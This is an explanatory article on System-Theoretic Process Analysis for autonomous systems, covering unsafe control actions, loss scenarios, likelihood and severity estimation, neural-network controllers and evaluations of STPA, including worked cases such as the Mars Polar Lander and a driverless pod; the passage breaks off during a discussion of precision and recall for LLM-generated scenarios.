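# Loss scenarios in STPA for autonomous systems, and how their likelihood and severity are estimated

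## STPA and the terms of risk

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which engineers use to look for ways a system could cause harm before it does. STPA users treat an accident as a failure of control. They draw the system as a set of human and automatic controllers that send commands and receive information back. Then they look for commands that would be dangerous, and for reasons a controller might send them or fail to send necessary ones. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, developed the method from her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she set out in the 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*.

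The method has spread well beyond aerospace. Reykjavik University's *What is STAMP/STPA?* lists medicine, defence, nuclear power and cars among the fields that use STAMP, and MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) names standards that draw on STPA in several of these fields. In March 2025 the engineering body SAE released J3307, a standard for using STPA in any industry. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) reports that people from more than 47 companies worked on it over five years.

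### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Most older methods of hazard analysis start from parts that fail. In fault tree analysis, engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they go through the parts one by one and ask what would happen if each failed. With both methods, they can estimate how often each part fails and combine these numbers into an estimate for the whole system. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in *STPA Handbook* that this procedure assumes the parts work independently, behave the same alone as in the assembled system, and are not connected by feedback loops. These assumptions held well enough for the electromechanical equipment of the 1960s. Testing caught most design errors, and the remaining failures were mainly hardware wearing out or breaking at random.

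Software does not wear out, but a program that behaves consistently and meets its written requirements can still be dangerous if those requirements are wrong. *An STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) distinguishes component failure accidents, in which something breaks, from component interaction accidents, in which every part works as specified but the interaction between them causes harm.

Leveson and Thomas give the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft was supposed to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors on its legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also set off those sensors. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, so the software registered a landing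 and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. A fault tree built from sensor and engine failures would have missed this accident, because both were working.

Leveson (2024) argues in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* that software and autonomy are introducing new causes of loss. In a recent case, a power blackout and a disruption of wireless communication in San Francisco on December 22, 2025 left a fleet of Waymo robotaxis standing still and blocking several junctions. Pimentel and Guska (2026) analysed situations of this kind in *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*. Although the power grid did fail in San Francisco, their list of possible causes also includes overloaded remote operators and slow communication links, which cannot be found by counting broken parts inside a car.

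STAMP, the model underlying STPA, covers both sorts of accident. It treats safety as keeping a system's behaviour within limits. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and toxic substances must stay inside the plant. Someone or something must enforce each limit, and an accident means that the enforcement was inadequate. A broken part is one possible cause of inadequate enforcement, so STAMP includes the older explanations and adds others.

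### Three steps, applied to a driverless pod

*Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System* (Khastgir, 2021) applies STPA to a pod, a low-speed electric shuttle that drives itself under a limited range of conditions and has a remote dispatcher.

In the first step of STPA, analysts identify the losses they want to prevent. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept. Khastgir chose four for the pod: a collision with an outside object or damage to the vehicle (L1), a journey not completed (L2), a journey that takes too long (L3), and death or serious injury (L4). Lateness counts as a loss because a loss can involve anything stakeholders value, even if nobody is injured.

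A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. Designers separate hazards from losses because they control only part of what turns a hazard into a loss. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, engineers cannot choose the wind or move the nearby town, but they can keep radioactive material from escaping. A release is still a hazard on a day when the wind blows out to sea, even though it may hurt nobody. Khastgir listed five hazards for the pod and linked each to the losses it could cause.

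| Hazard | Linked losses |
|---|---|
| H1: the pod does not keep a safe distance from nearby objects | L1 |
| H2: the pod enters a dangerous area | L1 |
| H3: the pod exceeds safe limits of speed or force for its surroundings | L1, L2, L3 |
| H4: occupants face harmful effects, such as fire or a door closing on them | L4 |
| H5: the pod does not follow an efficient, complete path to its destination | L2, L3 |

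None of these entries is a component fault such as "brake failure". That would be a cause, and listing causes this early tends to hide other ways of reaching the same state. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the pod must keep a safe distance from nearby objects".

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, which models the system as feedback loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about the result. The controller contains a control algorithm, which selects the action, and a process model, which holds the controller's beliefs about the controlled process and its surroundings. For software, these beliefs are the current values of its internal variables. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a lander crash in these terms. False feedback indicated a touchdown, so the process model showed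 the craft on the ground, and the control algorithm sent the command that would have been correct if the craft had landed.

One of the pod's controllers is the local path planner, the software that requests changes in the vehicle's motion, such as braking. Its process model has to include whether anything is in the way, and it depends on separate obstacle-detection software for that information. An arrow from the planner to the vehicle in the diagram means only that the designers have provided a route for the command. Leveson and Thomas stress that the command may not arrive and that the vehicle may not carry it out.

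The third step identifies unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a control action, or its absence, that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen and say the list is provably complete. The examples below come from the pod, an aircraft's automatic brakes, and a table for an AI-based mobile robot that MIT (2026) posted among its workshop papers.

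| How the action is unsafe | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The path planner does not brake although the pod is moving and there is an obstacle in front | Khastgir |
| Provided | The automatic brakes come on during a normal takeoff | Leveson and Thomas |
| Wrong timing or order | The path planner brakes only once a conflict with the obstacle is unavoidable | Khastgir |
| Wrong duration | The robot keeps its stop command on with no person present | MIT |

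Duration matters only for continuous actions, such as holding a brake on, and not for single "start" or "stop" signals, though these can still come at the wrong moment. Leveson and Thomas's scheme counts an action of the wrong size or direction as "provided", but analysts sometimes list it elsewhere. The mobile robot's table, for example, lists slowing to 1.5 metres per second near a person, where the limit is 1.0, under wrong timing or order. Such misfiling does little harm because the danger is still listed, and analysts use the four headings mainly as a checklist for finding dangers.

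Whether a control action is unsafe depends on its context. Braking can be safe or unsafe, and designers would not have included a command that was always dangerous. An unsafe control action (UCA) must therefore name the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the circumstances and the resulting hazards. The circumstances must be the true state of the world, even if the controller believes otherwise. Pimentel and Guska's first UCA, "timid driving behavior", falls short as worded because it doesn't name the circumstances. Timid driving may block a junction where the traffic lights are dead, but it may be appropriate near a school.

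The 12 control actions in Khastgir's pod yielded 70 UCAs. In one of them, UCA 15a, the local path planner does not provide braking when there is a valid local path, the pod is moving and there is an obstacle in front. Khastgir linked this UCA to every hazard in the list except H3.

The fourth step of STPA identifies loss scenarios, which explain what the earlier steps do not, such as why a working planner would not apply the brakes. A loss scenario describes the causes that could produce an unsafe control action or stop a safe one from taking effect.

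### Likelihood and severity

Leveson and Thomas call STPA "a worst-case analysis method". If an aircraft's automatic brakes came on during takeoff, the crew might well notice, switch the unit off and fly away safely, but analysts would still keep the UCA on the list. They also keep it if the design includes a backup, because the backup may not work. Analysts ask only whether a command could lead to a hazard, and none of the four steps produces a probability.

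This rule is sensible for someone who is still designing the brakes and can forbid the command, but it is less help to someone with 70 UCAs, even more scenarios and money to fix only a few. Leveson and Thomas suggest setting priorities by having stakeholders rank the losses, with each finding taking its rank from the losses it traces to. The ranking is then only as good as those links. In Khastgir's table, failing to brake for an obstacle traces through H4, the hazard about harm to occupants, to L4, death or injury. Braking too late for the same obstacle traces to H1, H2 and H3, none of which leads to L4. Ranking the pod's UCAs only by their links would therefore treat late braking as unable to cause death or injury.

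People who build or approve such systems usually want two further quantities, severity and likelihood. Severity is the amount of harm an event does, given as a category or as a physical quantity such as impact speed. Likelihood is the probability or rate of an event for a stated unit (a run, an encounter, an hour, a mile) under stated conditions. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, as presented by the American defence-industry association NDIA, defines an assessed risk as one severity category together with one probability level. The top severity category, "catastrophic", includes any mishap that could result in death.

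Unit and conditions are easy to drop when people pass a number along, and without them the number is useless. Suppose that a delivery drone comes too close to an obstacle in 5% of its encounters in strong wind, and never in calm air. Suppose also that each flight involves four encounters, and that one encounter has no bearing on the next. The chance of at least one violation on a flight in strong wind is then

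1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ ≈ 0.185,

or about 18.5%. If the wind is strong on one flight in ten, the likelihood per flight, over all flights, is about 1.9%. Move the same drone to a coast where the wind is strong on four flights in ten, and it rises to 7.4%. The controller has not changed at all. What changed is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the conditions that a system will meet in use. "5% per flight" would be wrong in both places.

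The event needs the same care, since coming too close is a hazard and hitting something is a loss, and the loss will be rarer. Aviation engineers are used to specifying the event, the condition and the unit. One requirement that Leveson quotes in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* limits unintended braking of all wheels, during the takeoff roll and after the decision speed, to fewer than five occurrences in a billion flights. Whether anybody can support such a figure when the braking depends on software is disputed. Leveson and Thomas doubt it, because software does not fail at random.

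Other researchers still want to estimate likelihood and severity, even for controllers that are harder to inspect than a brake unit. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Their test case is a drone that delivers packages in a forest. Nobody can tell from the network's parameters why it chooses an action, so they study its behavior in a simulator. Each run, called a rollout, produces a trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of states and actions. They search the trajectories for loss scenarios, which they also call failure modes, and aim to quantify how likely each scenario is and how severe the unsafe control actions are.

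They too describe STPA as a worst-case method, so the likelihoods have to come from outside it. A worst-case argument requires only one set of conditions in which the drone hits a tree, but estimating how likely it is to hit one requires knowing how often those conditions occur and what the drone does in all the others.

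## From unsafe control actions to loss scenarios

In the fourth step of STPA, Leveson and Thomas look for loss scenarios by asking why a controller would act unsafely and why a safe action would not take effect. Both questions are necessary because a hazard can occur without any unsafe control action. For example, an aircraft's brake unit can send the right command on landing, but a wiring error can stop the command from reaching the brakes.

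Analysts also add sensors and actuators to the control structure at this point, because to find causes they need to know which devices carry each command or piece of feedback. In the earlier steps they only needed to know that the command or feedback existed.

### Causes around the control loop

To explain a UCA, the analyst works backwards from it. Leveson and Thomas's main example is an automatic brake unit that should slow an aircraft during the landing roll but sends no command. The unit may have broken or lost power. In their other explanations, the unit is in working order.

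A flawed control algorithm can cause an unsafe control action. The specification may be wrong, programmers may have implemented it incorrectly, or conditions may have changed since they wrote the code. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which the algorithm treats every earlier command as successful. A brake unit with this flaw would not resend a command after the brakes failed to engage. For human controllers, the algorithm is how they make decisions, which depends on training and procedures. A crew might see a fault warning for the brake unit but leave the unit on because their procedures do not tell them to switch it off.

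A sound algorithm can still produce an unsafe control action if the process model is false. The model can be false because feedback is incorrect, late or never arrives, because the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback, or because the designers did not provide any feedback. For example, the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. If the brake unit interprets this to mean that the aircraft has stopped, it will not brake even though the aircraft is still rolling.

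The analyst then has to explain why the controller's information is wrong. Suppose the brake unit treats the aircraft as still flying because no touchdown signal has arrived. Leveson and Thomas call this scenario unfinished until the analyst has asked why the signal is missing. The wheels may be skimming over water on a wet runway and turning too slowly, a filter may be delaying the wheel-speed reading, a crosswind landing may be producing conflicting signals, or a sensor or switch may have failed. Only the last of these is a component failure. Even a working sensor can give a misleading reading, because a locked wheel has zero speed however fast the aircraft is sliding.

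Another controller can also be the cause, because its unsafe command can make the controller that receives it act unsafely. The analyst should already have listed that command in step three.

To explain why a safe command has no effect, the analyst follows it from the controller to the machine. The command may get lost or arrive late, or the actuator may respond slowly. A faulty hydraulic valve may also apply the brakes without a command. If the command gets through, the controlled process may still not respond as intended. The braking system may already be in an alternate mode that bypasses the automatic unit, or hydraulic pressure may be too low. The brakes may also work correctly while the aircraft slides along a wet runway. Throughout the analysis, Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an adversary could cause the same problem, for example by faking the wheel-speed signal.

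### The pod's missing brake command

Khastgir applies this backward reasoning to UCA 15a, in which the driverless pod's path planner does not brake for an obstacle. In his explanation, the planner's process model wrongly shows no obstacle in the pod's path because the obstacle-detection software has not reported it.

Khastgir then looks for the causes of that silence. The recorded positions of the pod and nearby surfaces show no collision ahead. The covariance error is low, which indicates that the sensors agree, but they agree because all their feeds are late.

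Comparing sensors can catch one that has gone wrong, but it cannot catch a delay that they all share. If every feed runs half a second late and a child steps in front of the pod, every feed still shows a clear path for the next half-second, while a pod travelling at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres.

Khastgir turns the scenario into tests by treating its details as adjustable parameters. Two come from the context (the pod's speed and the obstacle's position) and two from the causes (the length of the delay and the type of sensor feed). The pass criterion is the negation of the false belief and its reason. Here, the planner would have to receive information about the obstacle despite the delay. For the whole pod, the 70 UCAs led to 250 parameters and more than 3,000 test scenarios. Two test scenarios can differ only in the value of a parameter, so they do not each represent a separate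 cause.

### Four classes with fixed wording

Working backwards in this way depends heavily on which causes the analyst thinks of. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) gives a more formal procedure. It sorts scenarios into four classes and gives each a fixed wording, with blanks for the controller, the action and the context. The table shows the wording for an action that is dangerous when provided, with the early engine shutdown on the Mars Polar Lander as an example.

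| Class | Wording | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | *Controller* provides *action* when *context*; an input correctly indicates *context* | The computer sends the shutdown command in the air, although the touchdown input correctly shows that the craft is in the air |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | Feedback does not adequately indicate *context*; *context* is true | The touchdown input does not show that the craft is in the air, but it is |
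| 3. Unsafe control path | *Controller* does not provide *action*; *process* receives it | The computer sends no shutdown command, but the engines receive one |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | *Process* does not receive *action*; *process* behaves as if it had | The engines receive no shutdown command, but stop anyway |

Each wording specifies what goes into one part of the loop and what comes out, and the analyst asks how both could occur together. In a controller scenario, the controller receives the right input but gives the wrong command, and the analyst asks why it would make that decision. In a feedback scenario, the analyst takes the true state of the system as given and asks why the controller's information does not show it.

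For the control path and the process, Thomas reverses the UCA. The analyst assumes that the controller behaves safely and asks how the same danger could still arise. The pod's UCA is a missing brake command, so the analyst assumes that the planner sends it. In the control-path scenario, the vehicle never receives the command. In the process scenario, the vehicle receives it but does not slow down. The pod's late sensor feeds belong under unsafe feedback.

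A controller scenario requires only one input to be correct, and another input may contradict it. When the explanation traces back to an input from outside the controller, the analyst stops at the controller's boundary and examines the source of that input as a feedback scenario.

Thomas also fixes the order of work:

1. Write the high-level scenarios by filling in the blanks, without looking for causes yet.
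2. Look for high-level solutions, such as a new requirement or an extra source of feedback.
3. Refine the scenarios by finding their causes, including causes that involve no failure.
4. Look for refined solutions that deal with those causes.

Looking for solutions early can save work. In the tutorial *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) has analysts refine a scenario only if they have not found a solution. For example, a mechanical lock that kept the engines running until the lander was on the ground would prevent an early shutdown, whatever the flaw in the software.

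The quickest way to refine a scenario is to ask engineers who know the system. On one project, Thomas got useful answers in under 15 minutes. For more rigour, the analyst can go through a general model of a controller, checking its responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs, operating modes and other inputs. The analyst also checks whether the controller might never update a belief, update it wrongly or too late, or stop updating it too soon. Thomas has tried this second method on many real projects and accepts that its extra rules take longer to teach.

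### The Mars Polar Lander as a loss scenario

Thomas uses the lander to show how an analyst can find a cause when nothing has failed. He starts with the feedback scenario, in which the touchdown input does not show that the craft is in the air. If the sensor is working but reports touchdown, something must have triggered it. In his simplified account, the sensor responds to vibration, so he would ask the engineers what could shake the lander's feet in mid-air. His answers include the legs unfolding and the parachute opening.

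The real sensors were magnetic. According to JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, each one reacted when the foot mechanism moved it relative to a magnet. The design should have worked electrically, although it was sensitive to noise.

The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The software accepted a touchdown signal if it lasted for two readings in a row, and most of the false signals in ground tests lasted that long, so it almost certainly accepted at least one. It stored this false touchdown and acted on it at an altitude of 40 metres, when the shutdown logic became active. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, compared with a planned 2.4. The designers made the shutdown so quick because the engines could tip the craft over if they ran for more than 50 milliseconds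 after landing.

The false signals were brief, so by this point the sensors were probably correctly indicating that the lander was in the air. This makes the crash a controller scenario too, because the software had correct current information but acted on a process model that still recorded the false touchdown. Thomas points out that the software lacked a requirement to keep the engines on unless there was an active landing signal. That requirement looks obvious once someone has written down the controller scenario, but is easy to miss in a thousand pages of design documents.

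In Thomas's account, every part met its specification. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) supports much of this. Neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the software was immune to the false signals. Engineers also corrected some wiring and did not repeat the full leg-deployment test afterwards. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's gives a slightly different account, in which the software was required to ignore the false signals, but the requirement was not specific enough, so the software met it as written without fulfilling its purpose.

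Thomas is only partly fair in blaming the oversight on a safety assessment that relied on failure-based methods such as fault trees. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior engineers built a fault tree for the descent that included the touchdown sensor triggering early. After the contractor described the software's design and testing, they were satisfied that this would not happen. They had identified the right event but not how the software would store a false signal and act on it later.

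The lander sent back no data from its descent, so this explanation is a reconstruction. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the review board found the evidence for it compelling but could not rule out other causes.

### Loss scenarios and failure modes

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a failure mode is a way a component can fail. An engineer might write "touchdown sensor gives false signal" and list "engines shut down early" as the effect. This is close to what happened to the lander, but it leaves out the unfolding legs and the stored signal, which made the accident likely.

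The omission greatly affects the likelihood estimate. The sensors had not failed, and the legs had to unfold on every landing, so with that software the chance of an early shutdown was close to one. An engineer who treated the false signal as a sensor failure would have estimated a much lower chance, because such sensors rarely fail.

The pod shows a different weakness of analyzing parts one at a time. If one sensor feed is late, it will disagree with the others, and comparing them should expose the delay. An engineer could therefore record a delay in each feed as harmless. The danger arises only when all the feeds are late together, and no entry for a single part covers that case.

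STPA users can lose the same information. Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake in step four is to list separate factors, such as "loss of power" or "wheel speed feedback is delayed", without a scenario to connect them. This essentially turns the analysis back into an FMEA. Listing functions instead of parts does not solve the problem. Thomas points out that marking each function of an aircraft as something that can fail does not reveal functions that are missing or unsafe as designed.

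Researchers who study learned controllers often use "failure mode" for a pattern of bad behaviour, such as a drone drifting into trees in a crosswind. The term describes what the controller does without explaining why. The drone might be receiving its position too late, or its training might have included too little wind. Both would produce the same pattern but need different fixes.

### Why the probabilities do not add up

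Once analysts have a list of scenarios, they may want to give each one a probability and add the results. The lander shows what can go wrong. Its feedback scenario (a false touchdown signal) and its controller scenario (a stored touchdown that the software never cleared) describe the same crash, so adding their probabilities would count it twice. The correct rule for two scenarios A and B is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

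The last term can be large when scenarios share a cause. In Leveson and Thomas's brake example, a wet runway contributes to two scenarios. It can keep the wheels from turning fast enough to signal a touchdown, so the brake unit sends no command. It can also make the aircraft slide after the brakes come on. Both can happen in one landing if the command comes late and the wheels then slide.

Suppose that in 1,000 landings, the touchdown signal is missing on 10 and the aircraft slides under braking on 12. Both problems occur on 8 of the landings because water on the runway causes both. Adding the two counts gives 22, but only 10 + 12 − 8 = 14 landings are affected. If the problems were independent, they would coincide on about 0.12 landings in 1,000, and adding the counts would be almost right.

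If the individual probability estimates are correct, their sum is a cautious upper limit on the probability that at least one of the listed scenarios occurs. It is not an upper limit on the total risk, because the analyst may have missed some scenarios.

Shared causes are more dangerous when people multiply probabilities. Thomas imagines an assessment that assumes all three touchdown sensors must fail together for the software to detect a false touchdown, and puts the chance of this at one in a billion. Three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, would give that figure. But all three legs unfold during the same descent, so the sensors can all give false signals without any failing. The pod's sensor feeds have the same weakness if one fault can delay them all.

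One remedy is to record shared causes explicitly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), which analyzes a proposed flight test, lists "common cause scenarios" separately from its UCAs. An analyst can then estimate how often a shared cause occurs and what happens when it does. For the aircraft brakes, the analyst would estimate how often the runway is wet, and then how often a landing on a wet runway goes wrong in either way.

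### When nobody can read the controller

In the test that Hobbs and colleagues propose, a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a piloted leader. Much of step four works as it does for ordinary software, because a position reading can still arrive late and an actuator can still jam.

Controller scenarios are harder to explain when the controller is a neural network. An analyst can still write that the network turns towards the leader although its inputs correctly show the leader close by, but has no readable decision rules to examine for the cause. There is no written algorithm to compare with the code, and no variable labelled "leader is close" to show how the network represents the situation. One way round this is to search simulated runs for patterns, as RL-STPA does.

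Hobbs and colleagues put a separate safety system around the network. This approach, called run time assurance, checks each command before it reaches the aircraft. If the command is safe, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the safety system chooses the closest safe command, which means finding the *u* that minimises

‖*u*<sub>desired</sub> − *u*‖²

while satisfying every safety constraint. The constraints have to take account of what the aircraft can still do. If it is at the minimum distance from its leader but closing fast, it may already be too late to avoid a collision.

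In Thomas's terms, this is a high-level solution, because engineers can use it without knowing why the network would give a bad command. But the safety system is also a controller with its own process model. If it gets the leader's position from the same faulty source as the network, one error can give both the wrong position. A human safety pilot and limits built into the test aircraft provide further protection in the proposed test.

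In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) look for causes in how developers build the neural network. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none modelled anything smaller than a whole component. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the development process and the network's internal layers.

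In the development loops, the developers are controllers. They prepare the training data, design and train the network, evaluate it and deploy it. The analyst can trace a problem in operation back through these stages and treat an error in the data or the training as an unsafe action by a developer.

Qi and colleagues demonstrate this on an automatic emergency brake for cars, controlled by a deep Q-network. The network estimates the future reward from each available action, called its Q-value, and normally chooses the action with the highest estimate. Because the network is trained by reinforcement learning, the developers prepare simulated driving situations and a reward function instead of a fixed dataset. The UCAs in the analysis include a wrong setting for the training process and an incomplete reward function. If the developers forget to include a secondary goal in the reward function,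 the trained network may give the wrong braking signal.

The second set of loops follows information through the layers of the network. Ordinary STPA would stop at the finding that the braking component does not give the correct signal. DeepSTPA continues to the convolutional layer, which picks out features by moving a small window across its input. If the window or its steps are too large, the layer may miss important detail. Qi and colleagues also consider a gap between the estimated and true Q-values. They suggest four causes for this gap:

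- The network performs poorly outside the situations it trained on.
- It needs too many training samples.
- It gets rewards too rarely to learn from them.
- It strikes a poor balance between trying new actions and repeating ones that worked.

Their remedies include more varied training data and additional rewards during training.

The development loops fill a gap. An analyst who looked only at the finished car would have trouble finding a goal missing from the reward function, which is much like the requirement missing from the lander's software. The findings about layers are less convincing. An oversized window is a possible cause, but Qi and colleagues do not connect it to a situation on the road in which the brakes would fail. Their four causes could apply to almost any Q-network, and they are separate factors, not yet scenarios, by Leveson and Thomas's standard.

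Qi and colleagues, who designed DeepSTPA, rate it as identifying hazards and causes "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as doing so "partially", but they also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. They give these ratings in words, without counts. The layer findings are also of little use for estimating likelihood. An oversized window is a fixed property of a network, so it has no failure rate of its own. To estimate how often it would cause harm, an analyst would need to know which traffic situations depend on the lost detail and how often a car encounters them.

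## Tests of how well analysts find the scenarios

Analysts can't estimate the likelihood of a scenario they haven't listed. Before they attach numbers to an STPA analysis, they need to know how complete their list of scenarios is and whether a second team would have written a similar one. Completeness is hard to test because there is no full list of the ways a real system can cause harm. Researchers have mostly compared analysts' scenarios with one another or with later accidents.

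### Students with three methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran what they believed was the first controlled experiment to compare STPA with fault tree analysis and FMEA, and reported it in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. The subjects were 21 students in Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis. They worked in three groups of seven on the control software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used all three methods, one on each system. For each method, the group had two hours of training and then two hours to write one shared list of safety requirements for the software.

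| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated "recall" by dividing each group's count of requirements by the total that all the methods reported. Recall normally means the share of existing items that a search has found. The three methods' averages add up to 100%, so a requirement that every group found seems to have counted three times in the total. If all the groups had written the same perfect list, each method would have scored 33%. The measure therefore shows that STPA users wrote longer lists, but not how much they missed. It also gives full credit for wrong or trivial requirements.

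The share of problem types that each method covered is more informative. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements by the type of problem they addressed, such as a missing input or missing feedback. STPA covered a much larger share of these types than fault trees, but only a slightly larger share than FMEA. Part of the classification came from a list of control flaws by Leveson, who developed STPA, so it may have favoured that method.

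STPA took the longest, and the groups using it may have stopped only because their two hours were nearly up. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured efficiency by time alone, so they rate STPA as the least efficient method. But STPA users reported about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA users.

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, although they come from only nine lists. Because the participants were students, the results can show what beginners achieve after a short course, which is useful to a company new to all three methods, but not what an experienced team would find. Only one group tried each combination of method and system, so there is little evidence about repeatability. Two groups using STPA on the same brakes might have written quite different lists.

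### Checking the findings against real events

Problems that occur in service provide an independent check on how well analysts find scenarios. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that used this check. Experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. They did not learn which problems had occurred in operation until after the analysis.

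This design was good for measuring recall, since the organisers could have counted how many of those problems the participants found. Thomas and Van Houdt say that participants discovered real flaws that other teams had overlooked, but they report survey answers instead of the share of known problems found. Most participants thought STPA would catch the flaws behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice. They already knew what those flaws were, so their answers are weak evidence. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so this was not an independent evaluation.

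A case in the report's appendix is more convincing. In 2014, Rolls-Royce published an STPA analysis of an airliner's engine control system that had already passed its reviews and flown for two years. The analysts found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour and a subtle common-cause failure that could have been catastrophic.

Meanwhile, control systems with the same intended functions from other manufacturers or aircraft programmes won approval without STPA. Such a system later shut down both engines unexpectedly in operation, on two occasions. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the causes matched those in the earlier analysis. The changes made to the software and procedures after the second shutdown also matched that analysis's recommendations.

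Here the analysts had described the danger before it occurred, so hindsight cannot explain their success. But the shutdowns happened on systems similar to the one they had analysed, and Thomas and Van Houdt do not say how many engine-control problems the analysis missed. Thomas and Van Houdt also chose this case and about 60 others from a much larger literature. They say that when others reused the system as a test case, people with standard STPA training consistently found the same flaws, but they give no rate of agreement.

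### Trials of the formal procedure

Thomas designed his four-class procedure partly to make results more repeatable. Two analysts who start from the same UCA and follow the fixed wording should write the same high-level scenarios. He lists 14 applications between 2016 and 2024, in fields including nuclear power, spacecraft, aircraft and cars. He says that in every one the procedure identified critical scenarios or causes that people had overlooked.

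He also reports less repetition, clearer reasons for each scenario and less dependence on who does the analysis. The extra rules take longer to teach, but it is unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer. In some cases it took less time.

Thomas gives no counts and describes no control group. Analysts who examine a complicated system a second time will often find something new, whatever procedure they use. In a fairer trial, another team would spend the same number of extra days on the same system using the older procedure.

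The four classes direct the analyst to every part of the control loop, but the analyst still has to think of the causes within each part. For instance, the fixed wording doesn't prompt an analyst to ask whether all the sensor feeds on Khastgir's pod could be late at the same time.

### An aircraft flown by a neural network

In July 2023, the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, under the control of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Bowers and Thomas, describes the STPA work that preceded the flight. The work took 11 days in three sessions, including training. The team assumed that the networks could do anything at any time and asked whether the protections around them would be enough. They did not try to explain the networks' decisions.

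They found gaps in several of those protections:

- **Command limiters.** These kept each command within a safe range, but two commands that were safe separately could be dangerous together. The limiters also took no account of earlier commands, so they could not stop the network from making larger and larger swings.
- **Pilot display.** The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing. The display could show "autonomy mode" when the network was not in control.
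- **Automatic cut-off.** This disabled the network outside set limits of speed and altitude. Testers could not easily change the limits, so they could not test the cut-off without pushing the aircraft to the real ones.

A fourth finding in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* is that a scripted manoeuvre for returning control safely to a human introduced new risks. The summary also describes confusion over who was in control as potentially catastrophic.

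The team made these discoveries after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, so STPA added to what those assessments had found. Assuming that the network could do anything is a sound way to test its protections, but it does not show how often the network would send a dangerous pair of commands.

The Air Force reported a successful three-hour flight on July 25 (ASDNews, *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie Uncrewed Jet Aircraft*, 2023). Bowers and Thomas do not report whether any of their scenarios occurred during the flight. Even if none did, that would be weak evidence against the scenarios, because the team had recommended changes to prevent them and a rare event is unlikely to occur in three hours.

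Another flight-test team, McCafferty and Bumgardner, analysed a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320 with electric propellers in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*. They identified 73 UCAs from 33 control actions. They judged that STPA was likely to reveal more risks than a traditional test hazard analysis, although it took much longer and was worse at finding specific hardware and software failures. They do not report how many risks each method found.

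The analysts removed an unsafe control action (UCA) because several other things had to go wrong first. They also reconsidered or removed UCAs for which they could find no cause. Both rules kept the analysis manageable, but the second is risky. Analysts may find no cause because none exists or because they don't know enough about the system, and removing the UCA treats it as safe in either case.

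### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can produce a long list of scenarios in minutes. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the diagram of an aircraft braking system from Leveson and Thomas's handbook and asked it for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators who knew STPA judged 39 of the UCAs and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful. GPT-4o is now several generations old.

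These figures measure precision, which is different from recall:

precision = correct items found ÷ all items the model produced

recall = correct items found ÷ all correct items that exist

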